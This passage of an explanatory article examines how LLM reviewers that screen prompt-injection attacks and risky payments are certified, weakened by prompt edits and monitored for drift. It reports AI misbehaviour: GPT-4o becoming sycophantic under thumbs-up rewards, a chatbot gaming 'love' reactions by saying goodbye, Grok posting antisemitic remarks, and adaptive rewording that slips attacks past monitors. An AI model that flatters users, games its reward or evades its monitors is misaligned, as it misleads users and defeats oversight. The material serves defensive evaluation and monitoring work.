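- If it isn't lower, CRISP releases a rounded version of the held-out miss rate plus a safety margin, and records a failure.

Each check uses up part of the permitted 10% chance of error, so later prompts need stronger evidence. The search stops if CRISP can no longer release a result safely. CRISP uses the harmless held-out cases only at the end, when it picks the most permissive of the prompts that passed.

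This allowance can run out quickly on small datasets. Deepset, a collection of attacks that users type directly to an AI system, provided only 58 training attacks. Under a 10% limit, the first prompt that CRISP checked could miss at most one of them, and the next three could miss none. After those four checks, even catching all 58 would have been too little evidence that a prompt met the limit.

### What the two procedures achieved

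Jawad and colleagues tested the prompts on cases that neither procedure had used. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacks missed, followed by the percentage of harmless texts let through.

| Prompt | gpt-4o-mini, BIPIA | gpt-4o-mini, Deepset | gpt-5.4-mini, BIPIA | gpt-5.4-mini, Deepset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60 / 90 | 29 / 92 | 38 / 93 | 35 / 97 |
| ProTeGi | 19 / 80 | 7 / 95 | 15 / 78 | 11 / 99 |
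| GEPA | 33 / 90 | 16 / 95 | 40 / 95 | 15 / 100 |
| MIPROv2 | 37 / 88 | 29 / 97 | 21 / 88 | 24 / 99 |
| CPS, 10% limit | 6 / 84 | None passed | None passed | None passed |
| CRISP, 10% limit | 2 / 58 | 2 / 83 | 1 / 78 | 4 / 94 |
| CPS, 20% limit | 12 / 86 | 5 / 97 | None passed | 9 / 99 |
| CRISP, 20% limit | 11 / 86 | 13 / 95 | 14 / 85 | 5 / 99 |
| CPS, 30% limit | 25 / 88 | 16 / 96 | 17 / 86 | 15 / 100 |
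| CRISP, 30% limit | 20 / 86 | 11 / 96 | 18 / 89 | 9 / 100 |

Every prompt that passed stayed within its limit on the final test. The researchers also redrew the BIPIA cases 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the draws at a 20% limit and in all 50 at a 30% limit, and again none exceeded its limit on the test. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits. CRISP is therefore cautious and probably stops some harmless traffic that a less cautious procedure would allow.

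CPS found no acceptable prompt in 4 of the 12 settings, for reasons that seem to differ. Deepset had 149 held-out attacks, so a prompt from a pool of 20 could miss only five (3.4%) and still pass a 10% limit. With more attacks, the test would have allowed a higher observed miss rate. BIPIA had 903 attacks, so a prompt could miss about 149 (16.5%) and still pass a 20% limit. All 20 prompts for gpt-5.4-mini must have missed more than that, so the pool itself was too weak.

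CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings, but some of those prompts blocked many harmless texts. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA and a 10% limit, its prompt let through only 58% of harmless texts, compared with 84% for the CPS prompt. At the payments company, a 58% pass rate would stop about 830 good payments a day instead of 99.

Certification doesn't always find the best prompt, either. The study also tested gpt-5.4-mini on two tasks that involve screening an AI system's answers, both with a 30% limit. On leaks of confidential instructions, ProTeGi and CPS each let through 78% of harmless answers, but ProTeGi missed 15% of the leaks and CPS missed 21%. On disclosures of private data, MIPROv2 matched CPS's 97% pass rate and missed slightly fewer disclosures. CPS adds evidence, before anyone uses the prompt, that the miss rate is within the limit.

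A company whose pool fails could try a more varied pool before it turns to CRISP. All 20 CPS prompts came from one optimiser and one starting prompt. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 prompts for detecting scheming, 12 written by AI models and 3 by the researchers. Picking the best of these generally worked as well as further tuning by people or by optimisers, including GEPA. The extra tuning often fitted quirks of the synthetic training data. The study compared how well monitors separated scheming from normal behaviour and didn't test whether they met a fixed limit, so it supports trying the simpler method first but doesn't show that it will be enough.

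When CRISP does help, it seems to help early. In one BIPIA run at a 20% limit, the harmless pass rate on the test was 50% after one round, 82% after five and 83% after ten. CRISP then kept the same prompt through round 40.

If neither procedure finds a prompt, the company can collect more cases, give the reviewer more information or send more payments to a person. The last two options need approval, and so does raising the limit.

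### Setting a limit for each kind of attack

An overall limit on the miss rate can hide a serious weakness against one kind of attack. If that kind makes up a share s of all attacks, the reviewer can miss up to α/s of them without exceeding the overall limit α. In the payments example, altered bank details account for 5 of the 20 bad requests each day, so a 10% overall limit allows the reviewer to miss 40% of them, which is its actual miss rate on these requests.

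Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found an extreme case in tool calls, where an AI agent fills in fields such as an email's text or the account to pay. On one benchmark, the controls allowed every attacked field that determined where an action was directed, such as its recipient. The violation rate across all fields was still 2.9%, within the 10% limit set for them together.

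The company can fix this by setting a separate limit for each kind of attack that matters, but each limit needs its own cases. To certify a 10% limit for duplicates and another for altered bank details, with 20 prompts and a 10% chance of error overall, the company needs 57 cases of each kind without a miss. At five a day, collecting enough requests with altered details would take about 12 days. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration cases for fields containing credentials, such as passwords, which is too few to support a 1% limit. Their method combines the rarest kinds into one group, which brings back some of the original problem.

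### When the certificate lapses

The guarantee covers one prompt used with one model on cases like those in the held-out set. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the model, the users or the mix of attacks can invalidate it. The company must also handle faulty answers the same way in the test as in operation. The researchers' software treated an unreadable answer as "allow", which counts as a miss when the input is an attack, while the payments software treats such an answer as "stop".

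Thresholds and classifiers that work on one dataset can do worse on another. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds that kept language models' error rates within a target on one dataset, then applied them to another on which the models' underlying error rate was above the target. Errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found a similar problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. With one model, the chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless prompt was 99.6% when the training and test cases came from the same datasets, but 91.2% on datasets the classifier had never seen. A company that certifies its reviewer on a public benchmark should therefore expect more misses in operation, and will need new labelled cases if it retunes the prompt after its traffic changes.

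The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt, either. A fraudster whose first invoice fails can reword it and try again. Jawad and colleagues simulated this by sending many altered versions of 30 BIPIA attacks to gpt-4o-mini, counting an attack as successful if any version got through. With 100 versions of each, 80% of the attacks succeeded against the GEPA prompt, while no more than 7% succeeded against the CRISP prompt for a 10% limit. That is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is only two attacks. The same CRISP prompt also stopped 42% of harmless texts, so much of its resistance may come from stopping more texts of every kind.

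## How tuning the open parts weakens the fixed ones

A miss-rate test covers only the wording the company tested, and staff keep editing that wording afterward. Most edits are small and well meant, and none touches a frozen part. But the frozen parts act on the reviewer's verdicts, which the edits can change. For example, a rule that sends every high-risk payment to the finance department protects very little if the reviewer stops rating dangerous payments as high-risk.

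### A word changes its meaning

Suppose tuning has cut the payments reviewer's false-alarm rate to 4% and its miss rate to 5%, so its recall, the share of bad requests it stops, is 95%. The reviewer stops every payment it rates high risk, and the policy text defines "high" as any unexplained difference between the invoice and the supplier's record. Finance staff are tired of checking harmless payments, so someone redefines "high" as clear evidence of fraud.

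| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Payments sent to finance each day | 98 | 24 |
| Share of those that are really bad | 19% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| Bad payments missed each day | 1 | 6 |

Finance staff now check a quarter as many payments, and most of those they check are bad. Accuracy rises because the edit removes 69 false alarms and adds only five misses. But missed bad payments of up to 10,000 dollars each can now cost the company as much as 60,000 dollars a day, up from 10,000. The schema still permits the same three ratings, and the reviewer still sees every payment and can't approve more than 10,000 dollars without a person.

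The best clue in the daily figures is that finance staff confirm fewer frauds, down from about 95 in a five-day week to 70. Staff could easily mistake this drop for good news. Testing the reviewer on 50 known bad payments would settle the matter, because it would miss about 15 of them.

Models that moderate online content can show the same gap between accuracy and recall. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on one criterion at a time. When the criterion was harmful intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 92% of one set of comments correctly but found only 25% of those with harmful intent. The researchers derived the correct answers from another model's scores, so these figures are approximate.

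Changing a few words of a policy can change a large share of verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had five models read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether each was safe under a written policy. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, using phrases such as "should avoid" for "must not" and "clear and significant violations" for "any violation". This changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately included many cases on which people disagree. The models were right to respond to a different policy, but an editor at the payments company could change the policy while meaning only to tidy it.

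Edits that keep the meaning can change verdicts too. In the same tests, moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs, although three annotators agreed that the meaning was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five models, showed no such effect. Adding irrelevant details such as a version number or an audit date changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller models' verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. The payments company should therefore keep version numbers in its records and out of the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 judge models, also reports that rewording a request reduced agreement on all four tasks, though the loss mattered in practice on only two.

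A new definition can also have too little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed the criterion for judging responses in 1,000 medical conversations. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but did so for only 17% of one model's responses and 32% of another's. If the payments company tightens its definition of "high" after a fraud, it can't assume the reviewer has become stricter.

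Before approving a new definition, the company should run the old and new versions several times each on the same payments, because two runs of an identical prompt disagreed on up to 6.8% of cases in Weng and colleagues' tests. Someone should then read the payments whose verdicts changed. If nearly all of them went from "stop" to "allow", the edit has loosened the policy, even if its author didn't intend that. The company also needs to repeat the comparison when it changes models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested several definitions of hate speech on three small models and found that more detailed definitions reduced misses in some cases and false alarms in others.

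### A style instruction changes the judgment

Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so engineers added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. It limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no loss on any of the evaluations the engineers ran, and the company released the change with the new model on 16 April 2026.

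Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes. It had lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, and an update on 26 March had a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It had undone both by 10 April, before it introduced the third change, the length limit. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first.

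During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter text hurt the coding or give a sample size for the evaluation that showed the drop. One bad result among many evaluations can be due to chance, though this is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic blames the length limit in combination with other prompt changes, so testing a line by itself may not be enough. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. If a change might make the agent less capable, Anthropic also plans a trial period and a gradual release.

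Grok's failure in July 2025 was far more serious. Late on 7 July, an xAI update accidentally reactivated a set of old instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames three instructions that its engineers identified by removing lines and running other experiments. One encouraged Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response. The third asked for engaging replies that sounded human. xAI concluded that these lines sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging. The instruction about tone,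 in particular, made it follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

This is the company's own account, so it shouldn't settle the matter. The line about political correctness affects content as well as style, so the instruction about tone wasn't the only influence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if strong evidence supported them. Because xAI discloses little about how it trains Grok, outsiders can't easily judge how much of the behaviour came from the model itself.

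The failures of Claude Code and Grok are good evidence that an instruction about style can change substance, and that weeks of testing can miss the change. But Claude Code was writing software and Grok was writing posts. Neither was a reviewer that had to return a verdict in a fixed format, so their failures don't show how much a payments reviewer's miss rate would change.

A more direct test found small effects in most judges. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models score how well passages answered search queries. They kept the scoring rules and output schema fixed and varied the surrounding text from rude to extremely polite. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored more leniently than people did under a neutral prompt, became stricter at both extremes. Zhang and Li think tone mainly affected how strictly DeepSeek scored and didn't make it better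 at telling good passages from bad ones. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so tone wasn't the only difference.

The exact wording sometimes mattered more than the tone. One very polite prompt cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with human raters from 0.45 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other prompts, which a classifier rated as equally polite, had no such effect.

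Even a change in strictness alone is a problem for a payments reviewer. The reviewer might rank payments from safest to riskiest as before, but stop fewer of them because it now needs more evidence to rate one "high". A length limit could also reduce its reasoning if it writes the explanation before the verdict. After any style edit, the company should check whether the reviewer's use of each rating has shifted, and test the complete new prompt on known bad payments. Having a separate model write the explanation, as in the flood-warning system, would avoid most of the risk.

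### Small losses add up

Recall can fall a long way without any single edit doing much damage. Suppose each of ten edits loses 1% of whatever recall is left:

0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The miss rate has risen from 5% to 14%, so the company now misses nearly three bad payments a day instead of one. The sixth edit pushed the miss rate past the reviewer's 10% limit, although that edit did no more harm than any of the first five.

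Detecting one of these edits would take far more cases than most companies have. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard calculation for comparing two models, which works equally well for two prompts. If each version runs on its own set of cases, the number needed per version is

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the old recall and q is the new one. Setting a to 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alert at 5% when recall hasn't changed, and setting b to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 95% to 94%, n is about 6,400 known bad payments per version. A test for a change in either direction, like Kotawala's, needs about 8,200. At 20 bad payments a day, the company would need nearly two years to collect 6,400 for each version, even if it found every one.

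Running both versions on the same payments reduces the number required, because neither version can get an easier set by luck. In Kotawala's comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, this cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15, which would bring 6,400 down to about 3,000. Two versions of one prompt will probably agree more often than two different models do, so the reduction could be larger. In the best case, the new version misses everything the old one missed plus one more payment in every hundred. About 670 cases would then be enough, which the company could collect in five weeks. Engineers who use a calculator for this should check that it is designed for paired tests, because three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala examined give half the correct number if the user simply adjusts the result for pairing.

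Comparing each version with the original makes the accumulated loss much easier to detect. The tenth version's recall is 9 points below the original's, and finding a gap that large takes only about 130 cases per version, even without pairing. If the company compares the tenth version only with the ninth, it is again looking for a 1% loss and will probably miss it. Comparing with the original also detects unintended losses, such as those caused by the provider updating the model.

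Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Regulators accept a drug because it is not much worse than the current one, then accept another because it is not much worse than that, and after several rounds the newest drug may be clearly worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured the share of sick patients the software found and the share of healthy patients it cleared. Each proposed update lowered one share by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25.

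One approval rule compared each update only with the version in use and let each measure fall by up to 5 points. It approved about nine updates, and both measures dropped from 79% to 72%. A stricter rule compared each update with every version approved so far. It approved only about one update, and both measures stayed near 78%. Feng and colleagues designed these updates to provoke bio-creep, a gradual decline over a series of approved updates, so the simulation shows that it can happen but not how often.

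Comparing only with the original can fail as well. In another simulation, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between decline and improvement. The original version scored about 70% on both measures, so an update could lose much of the earlier progress and still do better than the original. The rule that used only the original for comparison approved more than 40 versions and ended at 75%, while the rules that also used later versions ended at 80%.

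The payments company should therefore compare each new prompt with the original, the last release, and the best earlier version. It should also limit the total loss of recall. The 10% limit on the miss rate isn't enough, since a series of edits could double the miss rate from 5% without exceeding it. The company has to keep the original prompt and its verdicts on the test cases, because the provider may retire the model it ran on. Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without also blocking many good updates. They suggest that experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

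### Complaints favour a looser reviewer

Suppliers complain about false alarms, but missed fraud can go unnoticed. Under the old definition of "high", this meant up to 79 complaints a day, compared with one missed fraud that no one reported. If the company edits the prompt in response to complaints, nearly every edit will make the reviewer more lenient.

Records of staff decisions have a similar bias. Finance staff check only the payments that the reviewer stopped, so they record its false alarms and catches but not its misses. If they judge a prompt by the share of stops they uphold, the new definition looks much better than the old one, at 58% against 19%.

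User feedback can lead to the reversal of a bad adjustment when users notice errors in both directions. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026 because some users had found it too slow. Users then complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after nearly five weeks. By contrast, users rarely complain when a payments reviewer has become too lenient.

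OpenAI had trouble with approval data in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

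OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had kept its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it believes the changes together reduced that signal's influence on the result.

User approval also misled the people who decided whether to release the model. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns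 about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. Retraining a model also changes far more than editing a reviewer's prompt does, so the payments company shouldn't expect an effect of the same size.

The bias in approval ratings also appears when only the prompt differs. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini factual questions under four prompts, three of which are relevant here, and then repeatedly challenged its answers. The model was accurate 81.9% of the time when the prompt put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when the prompt put agreement first.

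Nearly 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the default version and the most agreeable one didn't differ significantly, despite the 51-point gap in accuracy. They were discussing opinions and emails, so they weren't rating the factual errors themselves. But a company that chose among these prompts by user satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

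A company can write the same bias into its scoring rules. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) warns about rubrics that equate courtesy or supportiveness with deferring to the user and avoiding conflict. When developers train a model on scores from such a rubric, the model can become measurably more likely to agree with users. The payments company would run this risk if it trained its agent on the reviewer's ratings.

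If developers optimise strongly enough for an approval score, the score can stop reflecting what people want. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. It began to say "bye!" more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn.

In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the developers of a social chatbot used two models to predict which responses people would prefer, one trained on data from users and the other on internal data. The first predicted a win rate of 70.7% for version 12 of the chatbot, above the usual 50% to 65%, but the second predicted only 43.7%. In live tests, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two predictions, or an unusually high win rate, as a sign that they have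 tuned too far. The payments company can similarly compare complaints with recall on known bad payments. If complaints fall sharply after an edit, it should check recall before treating the edit as an improvement.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests requiring a high helpfulness score first and then optimising for "love", instead of adding the two scores together. Similarly, the payments company can use complaints only to choose among prompts that already meet the miss-rate limit.

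The company also needs to check some of the payments the reviewer allowed. If staff investigated a random 50 of these each day, they would find about one bad payment every five or six weeks under the old definition, and about one a week under the new one. That is much slower than testing the reviewer on stored cases, but it can uncover kinds of fraud that the stored cases don't include.

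## Finding out what has drifted

Suppose the payments reviewer stopped 117 payments a day last month and stops 60 a day now. The count alone doesn't show why. Someone may have edited the prompt, the provider may have changed the model, suppliers may be sending different invoices, or the payments agent may be making different requests. Each cause needs a different remedy. Undoing an edit won't help if the invoices have changed, and adjusting the reviewer to suit a faulty agent would hide the fault.

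### Four causes and how to tell them apart

An edit or a new model changes how the reviewer judges a given request, while new invoices or a changed agent change the requests themselves. An anchor set distinguishes these two kinds of drift because its cases stay the same.

| Cause | Verdicts on the anchor set | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the prompt | They change when the edit goes live | The old prompt, run today, gives the old verdicts |
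| The model changed | They change with no edit on record | The old prompt, run today, gives the new verdicts too |
| The incoming cases changed | They stay the same | The mix of invoices shifts, for example towards new suppliers |
| The agent changed | They stay the same | The agent turns the same stored invoices into different requests |

If staff edit the prompt in the same week the provider updates the model, the company can separate the effects of the two changes by running both prompts on both models and comparing the four sets of verdicts. If the provider has already retired the old model, the company needs its stored verdicts.

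*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, suggests a simple measure of change between versions, the share of cases whose outcome differs:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

A value above zero may just mean that the new version corrected mistakes. The measure also ignores direction, so the company still has to check how many verdicts changed from "stop" to "allow".

Some verdicts differ between runs even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If two runs of the unchanged reviewer disagree on 5% of the anchor set, a 6% disagreement after an update is weak evidence of drift.

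### How people edit prompts

Prompt drift is a gradual change in what a prompt makes a system do, whether or not its wording has changed. If the wording has changed, the edit history should show it, but developers often keep poor records. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects. Developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it. Only 22% of the commit messages (the notes developers save with a change) mentioned the prompt, and most of those were little more than "Update prompts".

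The researchers confirmed 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. One edit added "Keep it short!" to a prompt for chapters that were "not short". They also tried to check whether edits had worked as intended, but only 7 of 101 projects had usable tests or example inputs. The output changed as intended in four of these projects, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one.

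More recent studies cover the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In *Agent READMEs* (2025), 92 of 100 sampled commits changed the substance of the instructions, and edits typically came days apart. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) counted a few commits a month in mid-2024 and more than 2,900 in June 2025, most of which changed less than a tenth of the file. None of these studies covered reviewers. If reviewers' prompts change in the same way, through frequent small additions with vague notes, nobody will be able to remember what caused a shift. The company should save the full text of every version and record when it went live.

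### The same prompt on a different model

Researchers have measured how models change between versions since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan, they found large changes on several tasks, while repeated runs of a single version disagreed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how AI judges' marks changed between older and newer models. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 under one fixed prompt, which allowed five such comparisons. The average mark rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. In the other three comparisons, it rose by 125 points, fell by 71 and fell by 19.

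Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A payments reviewer that answers only "allow" or "stop" gives less information per case, so it needs a larger anchor set.

Sunkavalli also tried to correct the judges by adding a constant to their marks, estimated from 100 essays that people had marked. For one severe judge and a pass mark of 600, this cut wrong fails from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. A wrong pass is like a missed fraud at a payments company, so the company shouldn't correct a strict new model this way without measuring the miss rate again.

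Resetting a threshold works better when a new version still ranks cases in roughly the same order. On 57 of the research papers in Guo's tests, the two versions of Claude Opus had acceptance rates 44 percentage points apart, but their rankings correlated at 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. When each version picked its own top 30%, they agreed on 46 or 47 of 56 papers, compared with only 32 under their original ratings. If a reviewer gives no score, it has no threshold to reset, so its owner has to adjust the prompt instead.

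The remedy therefore depends on what has changed. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 judgments on an anchor set before a new judge takes over, and they distinguish three results:

- If the judge gives most cases the same score or can barely tell good from bad, don't use it.
- If the order of cases has changed by more than repeated runs would explain, score the cases again or keep the old judge.
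- If only its strictness has changed, recalibrate it.

An anchor set can give a wrong estimate of the size of a shift. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the anchors crossed the line between acceptance and rejection, but 33% of a larger pool did. Their anchors included specially constructed cases. The payments company should include a random sample of ordinary payments in its own set.

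These checks are needed even when the model name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour changed under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. At a low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in none later. One of the paper's measures of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score might have missed the change.

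People can also be too quick to suspect the provider. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4's database code passed every check one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's systems, but a single failure could be ordinary variation between runs.

An upgrade may bring no benefit to justify this work. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in judging accuracy between successive releases of one commercial model family. The company also cannot save effort by testing only the cases most likely to go wrong, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that identifies them.

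### When the cases change and the reviewer doesn't

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard because the cases it receives have changed.

The researchers tested it on chatbot conversations from online shopping, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. A judge scored 500 conversation turns in order. An optimiser could revise the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the human scores seen so far. They built three types of stream, Low–First, Split and Easy, and in each the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214.

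The table gives GPT-5.4-nano's average error as a judge, in points on the five-point scale. In Rubric Synthesis, a stronger model writes 12 new scoring guides, and the software keeps the best performer among those and the existing guide. The other method runs GEPA and then searches for useful worked examples. The figures for the frozen prompt are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

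| Stream and prompt | Items 164–214, before the shift | Items 215–265, just after it | Items 266–417, after one revision | Items 418–500, after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–First, frozen | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Low–First, Rubric Synthesis | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Low–First, GEPA and examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Split, frozen | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Split, Rubric Synthesis | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
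| Split, GEPA and examples | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Easy, frozen | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Easy, Rubric Synthesis | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Easy, GEPA and examples | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The frozen prompt's error rose by about half on the Easy stream. It fell on the other two streams because the new cases happened to suit that prompt better, while the tuned prompts got worse. The worst regression came from Rubric Synthesis on the Split stream, where its error tripled after the shift, to 78% above the frozen prompt's. After the next revision it was 106% above, and the revision after that brought it down to 36% below.

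The way the software tested its revisions may explain the delay. By default, it learned from the cases since the last revision and compared candidate prompts on the batch before that. At item 265, it therefore chose prompts by their results on items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern fits a prompt too specialised to earlier cases, but they don't establish the cause.

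With GPT-5.4-nano and with Gemma 4, an open-weight model, all six methods tested after the shift ended with lower median errors than the frozen prompt, but most didn't regain their full earlier advantage. Faster revision helped in a smaller trial on the Low–First stream. Running Rubric Synthesis each time the average error over 20 new cases reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, but required more revisions.

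The tuned prompts beat the frozen prompt, but this is only weak evidence against freezing, because the frozen prompt was an automatically generated first draft and a company would freeze one it had already tuned. Better evidence comes from the period between items 163 and 265, when the tuned prompts were themselves frozen. On the Split stream, one prompt's error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 as soon as the cases changed. A payments reviewer tuned mostly on duplicate invoices would run the same risk when fraudsters switched to altering bank details.

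The failed revision at item 265 is equally good evidence against changing the prompt at every sign of trouble. It makes more sense to keep the prompt fixed between reviews, revise it when labelled cases show a loss, and test each candidate revision on both recent and older cases. The company would also have worse information than the optimisers had. The optimisers received a correct human score immediately after every item, but the company may not discover a missed fraud until months later. Because the study measured average error, it doesn't show how much a payments reviewer's miss rate would change.

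### Whether the reviewer or the system drifted

Many companies use an AI judge to score a product's output and investigate when the average falls. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, points out that the product may be fine and the judge may have become stricter. Li's method adds a second monitor that watches only the judge:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of anchors. The judge scores them too, which establishes its usual gap from the human scores.
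2. During operation, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every five live items.
3. A statistical test checks whether the gap has moved. The product never touches the anchors, so only a change in the judge can move it.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for step 3, because each new check of the data is another chance of a false alarm. Li ran a common version, a 5% test on a rolling window, on streams where nothing had changed. It raised an alarm on 75% of them.

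Li's test works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the payments reviewer normally misses 5% of the bad payments in its anchor set. The company starts with an imaginary 1 dollar and bets that misses have become more common. Each bad anchor multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (m − 0.05)

where m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.9 and a catch by 0.9. With a 5% miss rate the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the money has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, says that a fair bet starting at 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The company can therefore look after every anchor and raise the alarm at 20. If it runs a second bet that misses have become rarer, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

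If the true miss rate rises to 15%, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 50 bad anchors on average. If the rate rises to 10%, that takes about 160, even with the best λ. Nobody knows the new rate in advance, so Li's software chooses each bet from earlier results.

A similar test watches the live output for a fall in quality. A rule then assigns the blame:

- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has drifted as far as anyone can tell.
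- If the anchor test raises one, the judge has drifted, provided that this alarm comes before the live one or within a set number of items after it. Li calls that number the guard window.
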